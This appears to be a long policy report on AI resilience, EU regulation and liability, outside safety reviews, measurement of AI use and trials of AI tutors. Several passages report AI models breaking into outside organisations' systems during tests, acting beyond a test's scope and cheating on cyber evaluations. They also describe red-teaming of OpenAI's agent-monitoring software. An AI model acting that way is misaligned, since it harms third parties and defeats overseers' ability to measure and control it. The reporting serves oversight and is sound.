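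| Adaptation (preventing later failures) | A verifiable identity and limited permissions for each agent; public incident reports; rewards for outsiders who find flaws; risk limits fixed in advance; tests before release; attacks by outside testers |
| Transformation (lasting improvement) | Defensive AI tools for people beyond its own customers; controls that let customers govern their own agents |

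To try it out, they searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 passages. For each indicator, they asked whether the company was committing to something or only hoping for it, and whether it kept the responsibility or passed it to customers. They chose Microsoft partly because it publishes so much, which makes any gaps more significant.

Microsoft did well on safety measures it can also sell, such as identity controls for agents and security software, and worse on promises that might cost it money. The documents contained no commitment to an emergency shutdown, and "remediation" generally meant fixing computers, not compensating people an agent had harmed. Microsoft's highest risk tier includes models that could fully automate AI research, but the company promises "further review and mitigations" for such models rather than ruling out deployment. Its guidance on recommended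 use leaves much of the responsibility for safe deployment with customers.

Simons and colleagues do not treat this as a grade. Microsoft may have safeguards it never mentions, and the ones it describes may not work. Nobody has yet tested whether two readers would classify the passages the same way, or whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer accidents. For now, the framework is most useful as a list of difficult questions to ask a supplier.

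They also warn that resilience could become "an empty buzzword". Technology companies use the word to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation, and they cite examples including the announcement of the $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. A company can also be resilient in ways that harm everyone else, such as a tobacco company that does well in recessions, which is their example.

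### When everyone is responsible

In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, adding that software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. In the Kolkata case, the maker of the cloning software, the phone company and the bank could each point to somebody else who might have stopped the payment. The victim, whose money it was, could not pass the responsibility to anyone else.

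A related literature describes how governments and companies hand responsibility to the public. The criminologist David Garland called this "responsibilization" in 1996, when writing about governments that could not bring crime down and so urged householders and shops to protect themselves. The historian Peter Norton describes an older example from road safety in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). American motoring interests popularised the word "jaywalker" in the 1920s, when much of the public still blamed drivers for killing pedestrians. Simons and colleagues acknowledge the same objection to resilience, which is that it can make a technology seem inevitable and leave the people it affects to adjust.

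The objection is partly about money. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from a cloning tool that criminals use to steal $30 million, and a $2 million check on users would prevent half the thefts. The check costs the company $2 million if victims bear the losses, but saves it a net $13 million if the company bears them. Public advice also takes people's time, which appears in no budget. If 20 million people each spend ten minutes learning to call back on a saved number, they spend more than three million hours in total.

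Members of the public still need to do some things themselves. The man in Kolkata was the only person who could have rung Ajoy. But the objection counts heavily against plans that start with public advice because it is cheap and offends nobody.

Supporters of a whole-of-society approach can reply that sharing responsibility among more people need not reduce what each of them owes. The law has long recognized this through joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers and leave them to settle their shares. A parliament can also assign duties, pay for inspectors and punish those who fail. Kickbusch and Gleicher, in their WHO study, likewise wanted shared work to be backed by mandates, money and audits. The European Union has gone further than most in trying this with AI.

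### The EU's powers since August 2026

The AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful models to assess and limit the harm those models could do. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

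A further regulation, which took effect on 10 August, sets out how developers must give technical access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains. The Commission's AI Office also has clearer powers to inspect premises and can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

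The first test came from the summer's escapes. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first such requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), though officially it was still assessing the companies' replies.

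The Commission may lose the argument. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans suggest that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Act has an unfortunate gap, because developers usually find out what a new model can do while testing it.

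Money and staff are another constraint. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff earlier in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds. Forty specialists can study two incidents closely, but they would struggle if every large developer had incidents within the same few months.

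The EU has also softened some firm duties. In July it postponed most rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes a smaller change. Companies used to have to "ensure" that their staff understood AI well enough. Now the Commission and national governments must "support and facilitate" companies' efforts. Cooley thinks the substance of the obligation survives, but a company now has less to prove, and an inspector will find it harder to show that a government has failed to facilitate those efforts.

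### Who pays for the damage

A fine punishes a company but does not compensate the victim. Compensation depends on liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must normally show that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it.

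It may be almost impossible for an outsider to prove that an AI product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence in a form that people can understand. If proof is still too difficult for technical reasons, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. This directly addresses the problem of many hands, since a company can no longer win just because its product is too complicated for a victim to explain.

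A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI because developers often say that they cannot fully predict what a model will do. Countries may choose whether to allow it. Germany is keeping the defence, except for genetic engineering, while Finland will continue to exclude it. A person harmed by the same failure could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

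The directive also leaves out financial loss, the kind that has come up most often so far. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. It adds that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear losses from AI agents. Under these rules, a European in the position of the man in Kolkata would probably recover nothing from the maker of the cloning software, both because he lost only money and because the software worked as its designers intended.

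When the loss is purely financial, contracts and banking rules decide who pays, and these are not ready for agents either. Suppose someone tells a shopping agent to spend up to €300 and it spends €900. The bank sees a valid payment but may have no record of the limit. Bankers discussed this problem at an industry conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Without a record of what the customer authorised, a bank can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer changed his mind.

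The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 the European Parliament argued about bringing it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and she wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act is mainly about preventing harm, and does not settle who compensates a victim when prevention fails.

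The European evidence supports about half of the reply to the objection. Lawmakers can name duties, and they took victims' difficulties seriously in the new directive. But only three of the 27 member states had written it into national law by late summer, and the Commission has not yet fined an AI developer under its new powers. The main test will come when the Commission tries to fine a company that objects and has more lawyers than the AI Office has staff.

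### Tools for joint work

Some tasks need cooperation more than punishment. Weyl and colleagues suggest secondments, in which people work temporarily in another sector. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act has let experts move between government and research institutions for decades, and the UK's AI Security Institute does something similar. An engineer from an AI company can show a regulator what to inspect. She may also be lenient with the company she will return to, so a sensible agency would keep her off cases involving that company.

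An advance market commitment is a promise to buy something that does not exist yet. A government might promise to buy a million licences, at €20 each, for the first phone software that detects 95 per cent of cloned voices in an independent test. Developers then know they have a buyer, and taxpayers pay nothing if everyone fails. Weyl and colleagues credit such commitments with a large part in the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, although that programme also paid for trials and factories in advance. A test for voice-cloning detectors is also harder to write than one for vaccines, because fraudsters might read the specification and adapt their methods to it.

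Shared standards let organisations work together without a common boss. The engineers who built the ARPANET began circulating proposals in 1969 as "Requests for Comments", and the internet's technical rules still develop that way. An industry coalition now has a standard for attaching to a picture or recording a signed record of how it was made and edited. This helps a newspaper prove that its photograph is real, but it would have done little for the victim in Kolkata, who had no reason to expect a signed phone call. Late standards also contributed to the EU's postponement, because companies did not yet have the ones they needed to show that they complied.

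Partnerships can also fail outright. Weyl and colleagues mention the smart-city coalitions of the 2010s but don't discuss any in detail. The best-known failure is probably in Toronto, where in 2017 a public agency chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a waterfront district full of sensors. The agency had expected a plan for about 12 acres, but the company proposed one for 190. Ann Cavoukian, Sidewalk Labs' privacy adviser, resigned when she learned that other firms would not have to strip personal details from the data they collected. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in 2020 and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, but the partners had argued for years about who would control the land and the data, which they would have done better to settle before announcing the project.

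### Industry influence

Governments should include companies in discussions about AI because companies know things that governments need to know, but companies could end up writing their own duties. Canada's council includes investors, and the EU has a 174-member advisory forum that includes companies, academics and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. A separate panel of 60 scientists advises on AI models, and its members are expected to publish declarations of interest, which don't remove conflicts but let other people discount the advice.

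The EU's July changes gave industry some of what it wanted. They delayed the rules after companies and national governments complained about the pace. But the Parliament and member states rejected the Commission's proposal to stop requiring companies to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk.

Influence over research is harder to see. The Noema essay calls for stronger courts and legislatures, which companies are unlikely to want, even though its three lead authors all have ties to Microsoft or Google. Funding probably affects what researchers study more than what they conclude. For example, few companies will fund research into how much compensation they owe.

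Anthropic goes further than most developers in proposing rules for itself. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the plan for binding tests would apply only to companies that train models above a computing threshold and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies.

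Anthropic responds to suspicion by saying that these rules would bind it and spare small competitors, and that public concern about AI is justified. It also wants Congress to override state laws only if the federal ones are at least as strict, a condition that a company looking for an easy regulator would be unlikely to set. It is vaguer about costs, saying it will pay its "fair share" if AI companies make transformative profits, but not what is fair or who decides. The duties it proposes are also mostly about testing and disclosure. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a form of liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after OpenAI's own agents did so. Parliaments could reasonably take up both offers and set the amounts themselves.

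## How can a country know what AI is doing to it?

A parliament that sets such amounts needs to know how much harm AI does, and few governments could tell it. Official figures on AI-enabled fraud are still scarce, and fraud is only a small part of what a country has to watch. It needs to know what AI models can do, where people use them, what goes wrong and how well its institutions would cope. Many different organisations hold the data, and they often have reasons to keep it private. For a single hospital, the questions might look like this:

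| What to watch | Example | Who has the best data |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do | Could an AI agent break into the hospital's network unaided? | Developers, and the few outsiders they let in |
| Where people use them | Do doctors paste patients' notes into a chatbot? | Developers and employers, who each see part of it |
| What goes wrong | Has a patient come to harm because of AI-written advice? | The hospital, its insurer and sometimes the developer |
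| How ready society is | Can staff restore the records from a backup? | The hospital, and auditors if they check |

Testing a model is not enough to measure the risk it poses to a country. A model that finds flaws in old software is a moderate danger to a country whose hospitals install updates promptly and a serious danger to one whose hospitals don't, but its test results would be the same in both.

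### Measuring readiness

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing the country as well as the AI model. The framework, which Simons and colleagues later adapted for companies, sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For a country, vulnerability includes background conditions such as heavy reliance on online banking. Coping capacity includes emergency teams and stocks of medicine, and adaptive capacity includes slower work such as training security specialists or checking who orders synthetic DNA.

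To try it out, Gandhi and colleagues filled it in for Australia from public sources, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. Some of their results were:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of firms with ten or more staff had suffered attacks (OECD average 19.5%) | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people (OECD average 4.6) |
| Coping capacity | A national response centre works around the clock | Second in the world for disease surveillance; two of six Queensland hospitals had held relevant training in the past year |
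| Adaptive capacity | 70% of businesses took precautions; 15% of government bodies met required standards | No duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

They concluded that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, purchase screening, training for chemical and biological attacks, government cyber defences and cybersecurity workforce. Australian officials probably already knew that most of these could be improved.

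The trial is more useful as evidence of how poor the data are. Gandhi and colleagues had no good count of cybersecurity professionals, so they used the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of those 1.8 million people presumably don't work in security. The entry for the national plan for chemical and biological emergencies includes a grade of B-minus from "CLAUDE", apparently Anthropic's AI model. Even the two figures for hospital beds come from different sources and years.

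Gandhi and colleagues did not attempt an overall score. They had no definition of a well-prepared country and no comparable results from elsewhere, so they couldn't tell whether Australia's figures were good enough. Nobody knows how much weight each indicator deserves, so a minister could choose the weights that gave the score she wanted. Suppose the cyber score were an average of the 70 per cent for businesses and the 15 per cent for government bodies. With equal weights it would be 42.5 per cent. It would be 59 per cent if businesses counted for four-fifths, and 26 per cent if government bodies did.

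Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use these assessments to adjust their safeguards by country. That seems unwise for safeguards against cyberattacks, because someone in a well-defended country could use a lightly restricted model to attack a hospital abroad. The framework looks more useful as a checklist for the country itself, particularly if officials replace questionnaires with direct tests. A list of hospital servers that nobody has updated would be much harder to dismiss than a survey in which hospitals say they follow good practice. The UK plans to do some of this testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

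### What AI security institutes do

An AI security institute is a public body that tests frontier models and studies their dangers. The UK opened its AI Security Institute in 2023 as part of its science ministry. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute. Developers let its staff test leading models before release, for example to see whether a model can break into a network.

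Other institutions can use some of this work to judge how much time they have to adapt. The AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This gap directly measures the adaptation buffer, though only for cyber capabilities. A hospital regulator that reads about a dangerous new closed model can assume that criminals will have something similar within about half a year.

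The tests are becoming harder to run and to interpret. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats may get a high score without having the skill being tested, so testers have to check how it reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right.

The institute has also had an accident while testing a model. It asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 attempts, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To its credit, the institute published its own account on 4 August, and it no longer gives models internet access by default.

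The institute depends on developers' cooperation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that only the UK and the United States get models before release, and that he would consider a law to force testing if needed, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A member of the House of Lords had asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding powers. The government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model, but its safety unit has only about 40 people.

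A body that relies on both ministers and companies might be tempted to reassure everyone, but there is some evidence that the UK institute resists this. On 29 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute described "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. The message also suited Burnham, who wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, so a better test will come when the institute has unwelcome news for a prime minister. The government also has a financial tie to the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic will supply a new state biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

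### What outside reviewers can learn

Developers' claims about safety usually rely on evidence that only the developers have seen. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the few outside groups that get to check those claims. It has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. How much METR learns, and how much the public learns from it, varies a good deal with the terms each company sets.

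*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers had only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do so much harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

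OpenAI gave reviewers much deeper access. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks looking for gaps in the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. (Kaufman works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) They could read OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new weaknesses and wrote a 61-page internal report for the company. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but that METR has not checked the fixes.

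The longest of the three reviews, at Anthropic, examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

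In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was much less certain. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because developers tie precautions to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

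Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since a rival could learn from a description of what makes research faster. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same details might alarm regulators. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. They know about the redactions only because METR had insisted on the right to disclose them and to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a trial with four companies earlier in the year, found no redactions that were important to its conclusions, with a few exceptions.

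Reviews can improve what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. But METR can review a company only by invitation, and a company with something to hide could decline to invite it or offer three weeks instead of eleven. A government could partly solve this by giving its own inspectors the right bank supervisors have to see everything in confidence. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, but would no longer depend on what the company chooses to show.

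### Counting what goes wrong

METR's work at Anthropic also led by accident to the discovery of another break-in. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' security tests and reported the three break-ins at outside organisations that later drew the AI Office's attention. In August, while putting together records for METR, staff noticed some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed, of roughly 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

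The search found all four cases that people already knew about, which is fairly reassuring, but it might miss a kind of incident that nobody thought to look for. Few organisations keep such complete records. If a leading developer took seven months to notice a break-in by its own model, a town council has little chance of noticing that a chatbot has been giving wrong advice about housing benefit.

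Public databases of AI incidents give an even less complete picture. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects mostly news reports, and the OECD's monitor searches the news automatically. Both show what kinds of failure are possible, but they are poor guides to how common each kind is, because journalists prefer dramatic cases and rarely hear about a loan that software wrongly refused. Gandhi and colleagues found no documented case of the Australian government using such a database.

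Legal duties to report can fill some of the gaps. California's 2025 act gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state is due to publish anonymous summaries from 2027. But these duties, like the European code of practice, apply to developers of the most powerful models. A bank or clinic that uses AI badly may have to report a data breach or an injured patient under older rules, but the form may have no field for AI involvement.

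More complete reporting can make a safer country look more dangerous. Suppose one country has 1,000 serious AI incidents a year and records about 5 per cent of them, while another has 400 and records about 25 per cent. The official totals are 50 and 100, so the safer country appears twice as dangerous. A government that judges its agencies by these totals gives them a reason to stop looking for incidents.

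Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA rather than to the regulator that licenses them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. A similar arrangement for AI would probably bring in many more reports of near misses, though it would do less to reveal incidents that companies fail to notice. It would also need limits so that a developer couldn't avoid compensating victims by reporting an incident quickly.

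### Counting who uses AI

A country also needs to compare the number of AI incidents with how much people use AI, just as it compares road deaths with miles driven. Twice as many incidents would be an improvement if people were using AI ten times as much. But estimates of AI use depend heavily on the question asked.

| Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian businesses, mid-2025 | AI to produce goods or services, over a year | 12% |
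| US businesses, autumn 2025 | AI to produce goods or services, over two weeks | About 10% |
| US businesses, end of 2025 | AI in any business function, over two weeks | About 17% |
| Small and medium-sized Australian firms, April 2025 | Using AI or intending to | 44% |
| Australian individuals, 2025 | Regular or semi-regular use | 50% |

The American figures show most clearly how a survey question's wording affects measured AI adoption, because the old and new figures come from the same survey. Late in 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question to cover AI use in any business function, even if a firm used AI only to write advertisements or sort invoices. Measured adoption rose by more than half within weeks, although firms had hardly changed what they did. Plotting the old and new figures as one series would give the false impression of a boom.

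The Australian figure for firms is higher still, partly because it includes those that only plan to use AI. It rose from 35 to 44 per cent in a year, and firms that only plan to use AI could in principle account for the whole increase.

The measured rate of AI adoption also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. Suppose nine companies have 10 employees each, a tenth has 910, and only the tenth uses AI. Then 10 per cent of companies have adopted AI, but 91 per cent of employees work for a company that has. Neither figure shows how many of those 910 people use it themselves.

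Developers can see what people do with their products, while surveys rely on people who may forget or exaggerate their use. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses software to sort samples of Claude conversations by the kind of work they resemble. In the first edition, more than a third were about software and mathematics. The index can reveal a new use within weeks, but it covers only one company's customers. Anthropic often cannot tell whether someone is at work or at home, it cannot see how firms use open-weight models on their own machines, and it decides what to publish.

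Surveys and usage data can give opposite impressions of a country's AI use. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries that Gandhi and colleagues cite, 50 per cent of Australians used AI regularly, compared with an average of 66 per cent. Yet in the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's index, Australia used Claude about four times as much as its working-age population would predict. Both can be right because the survey counts people, while the index counts conversations. In the survey, someone who asks one question a week may count as much as a programmer who uses AI all day. Claude may also be more popular relative to other chatbots in Australia than it is elsewhere.

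Statistics offices could learn more about AI use by keeping one narrow and one broad survey question unchanged for years, and by asking all the large developers for usage totals by industry and region. Developers might agree if the office kept each company's figures confidential, as it does with ordinary business surveys. The UK plans to spend £10 million a year on understanding how AI will change jobs, and that work will depend on good figures for who uses AI and for what.

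### Finding and keeping experts

All of this takes people who understand the technology, and AI companies want to hire the same people. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited better than many expected. An earlier page from the institute lists just over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute has since more than tripled that number. Its staff can test models that few outsiders can access, and some of them presumably prefer to work for the public. But the headcount does not show how long they stay, and a specialist who leaves after a year takes much of what she has learned with her.

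The institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, generous for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies offer. Paying 100 specialists an extra £200,000 each would cost £20 million, less than a third of the institute's annual budget before the new money. The obstacle is therefore more political than financial, because few ministers would want to defend paying a researcher about twice as much as the prime minister.

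Watching the largest developers would also take quite a small number of people. Keeping a team the size of METR's at Anthropic in each of five companies all year would take about 13 people in total. They would need to be very good, and METR's team was looking at only one question, but a medium-sized country could afford several times that number. Governments can also borrow experts, as the EU's AI Office already does by getting technical help from METR, though an agency that borrows all its experts will struggle to tell when they are wrong.

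The shortage of expertise is probably harder to fix in ordinary regulators, hospitals and councils. The British government wants existing regulators to oversee AI where people use it, which would require each of them to have somebody who can tell when a supplier's figures make no sense. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, a specialist named Wallich, speaking in a personal capacity, argues that government capacity has to grow faster because "the gap between capability and oversight is still widening". A central institute can train and advise these bodies, but its 100 or so specialists cannot inspect every diagnostic tool in the health service or every chatbot in a tax office.

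## What helps pupils and workers through the change?

Better figures on AI use might help a government find pupils who have stopped doing their own homework or copywriters who have lost their clients, but it would still need something useful to offer them. Most national plans offer some form of education. Research on AI in schools is very new, and its results conflict. Research on retraining goes back decades and is more reliable, but the results are fairly discouraging for the general courses that governments offer most often.

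### Three trials of AI tutors

Three large trials of AI tutors that reported in 2026 produced one good result, one small one and one bad one. In each, researchers chose by lottery which classes, year groups or instructors got the tutor, so differences between the groups should come from the tutor or from chance. They measured the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 SD would move a pupil from the middle of her year to about the 60th percentile.

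| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks in late 2025 | Two school years, 2024–26 | One term in autumn 2025 |
| Tool | Google's Gemini | Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | A GPT-4o assistant on the course website |
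| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Result | Maths scores up 0.26 SD | Maths scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year | Grades down 0.37 SD in matching courses, 0.29 SD overall |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how teachers in Sierra Leone built the AI tutor into their lessons. The teacher introduced a topic, pupils worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed it. Teachers of the comparison classes had the same training, and an outside company designed and ran the tests. Google equates the gain from about 15 hours of use with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is so large partly because pupils in poorer countries learn little in a typical year, only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations on these figures.

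The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans and sample sizes, lists only 1,423 pupils in the balanced panel, about four-fifths of those who enrolled. Google estimates that pupils who started one SD above average in maths gained about 0.45 SD, while those who started one SD below gained about 0.06, so the tutor widened the gap. Google was testing its own product, but it was open about the widening gap and called it a common problem in educational technology.

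*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee among pupils who were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. Randomly chosen year groups spent that session on Khan Academy, a nonprofit's maths website, where the AI tutor Khanmigo offered hints but no answers. The gain was about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI, probably because pupils hardly used the tutor. The typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which she made mistakes.

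In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, stresses a larger figure from the same trial, the 0.14 standard deviations that Oreopoulos and Low estimate for a full year of active participation. Both figures are legitimate, but a school district deciding whether to buy the programme should use the smaller one, since its own pupils will also join and leave partway through.

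The software costs about $15 per pupil a year, so even a small gain can be worth having. One-to-one human tutoring produces an average gain of about 0.3 SD and often costs several thousand dollars. At $3,000, each tenth of an SD costs $1,000, compared with roughly $21 for the software, not counting the sessions and staff the district was already paying for. But a pupil who is far behind needs the larger gain, and a school cannot get it by buying more of the software.

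*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland planned to give its assistant to all 40,000 students, but the provost asked for a trial first. In that trial, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found lower grades and a 0.90 SD drop in online participation, such as quizzes and discussion posts (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

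However, the tutor itself may not have caused the damage. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students who had the assistant ever opened it, and that about 40 per cent of those did so once. If it hurt only the people who used it, each of them would have to have lost about

0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD,

enough to take an average student into the bottom 3 per cent. That isn't believable for a chatbot that many of them tried once. Perhaps the instructors taught differently once they had an assistant, or perhaps the lottery put a few tough graders in the same group, which can easily happen with only 30 instructors.

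Another trial got nearly the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students and gave instructors technical help to design their own tools. Some instructors built coaches that answered questions with more questions, and others had students interview simulated business people. Scores rose by 0.32 SD in exams that students sat without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. But Maryland's instructors could also choose their assistant's materials and switch it to a mode that guides students instead of answering them. Only two ended the term with that mode on. The technical help from Li's team may therefore have mattered as much as the freedom to design the tools.

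The most consistent lesson is that pupils seldom use an AI tutor just because it is available. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions. In Sierra Leone, where the teacher set aside lesson time for the tutor, 69 per cent of pupils reached the planned 12 hours of use.

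### What lasts

*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pooled the results of other studies on whether AI helps pupils. All 39 were favourable, but the auditors found serious flaws in them.

A stricter search finds much less evidence. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford for the AI Hub for Education, started from 1,686 papers and found 52 that could reliably separate cause from coincidence. Most of those on students come from universities. Only five of the 32 newest tested tools for pupils in American schools, though the previous edition of the review had no such studies.

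Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps reliably. One study they cite looked at an online maths platform before and after ChatGPT appeared. Some practice problems were plain text, which students could paste into a chatbot, and others used graphs, which were harder to copy. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and they also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. No one directly observed students using a chatbot to cheat, but that seems the most likely explanation.

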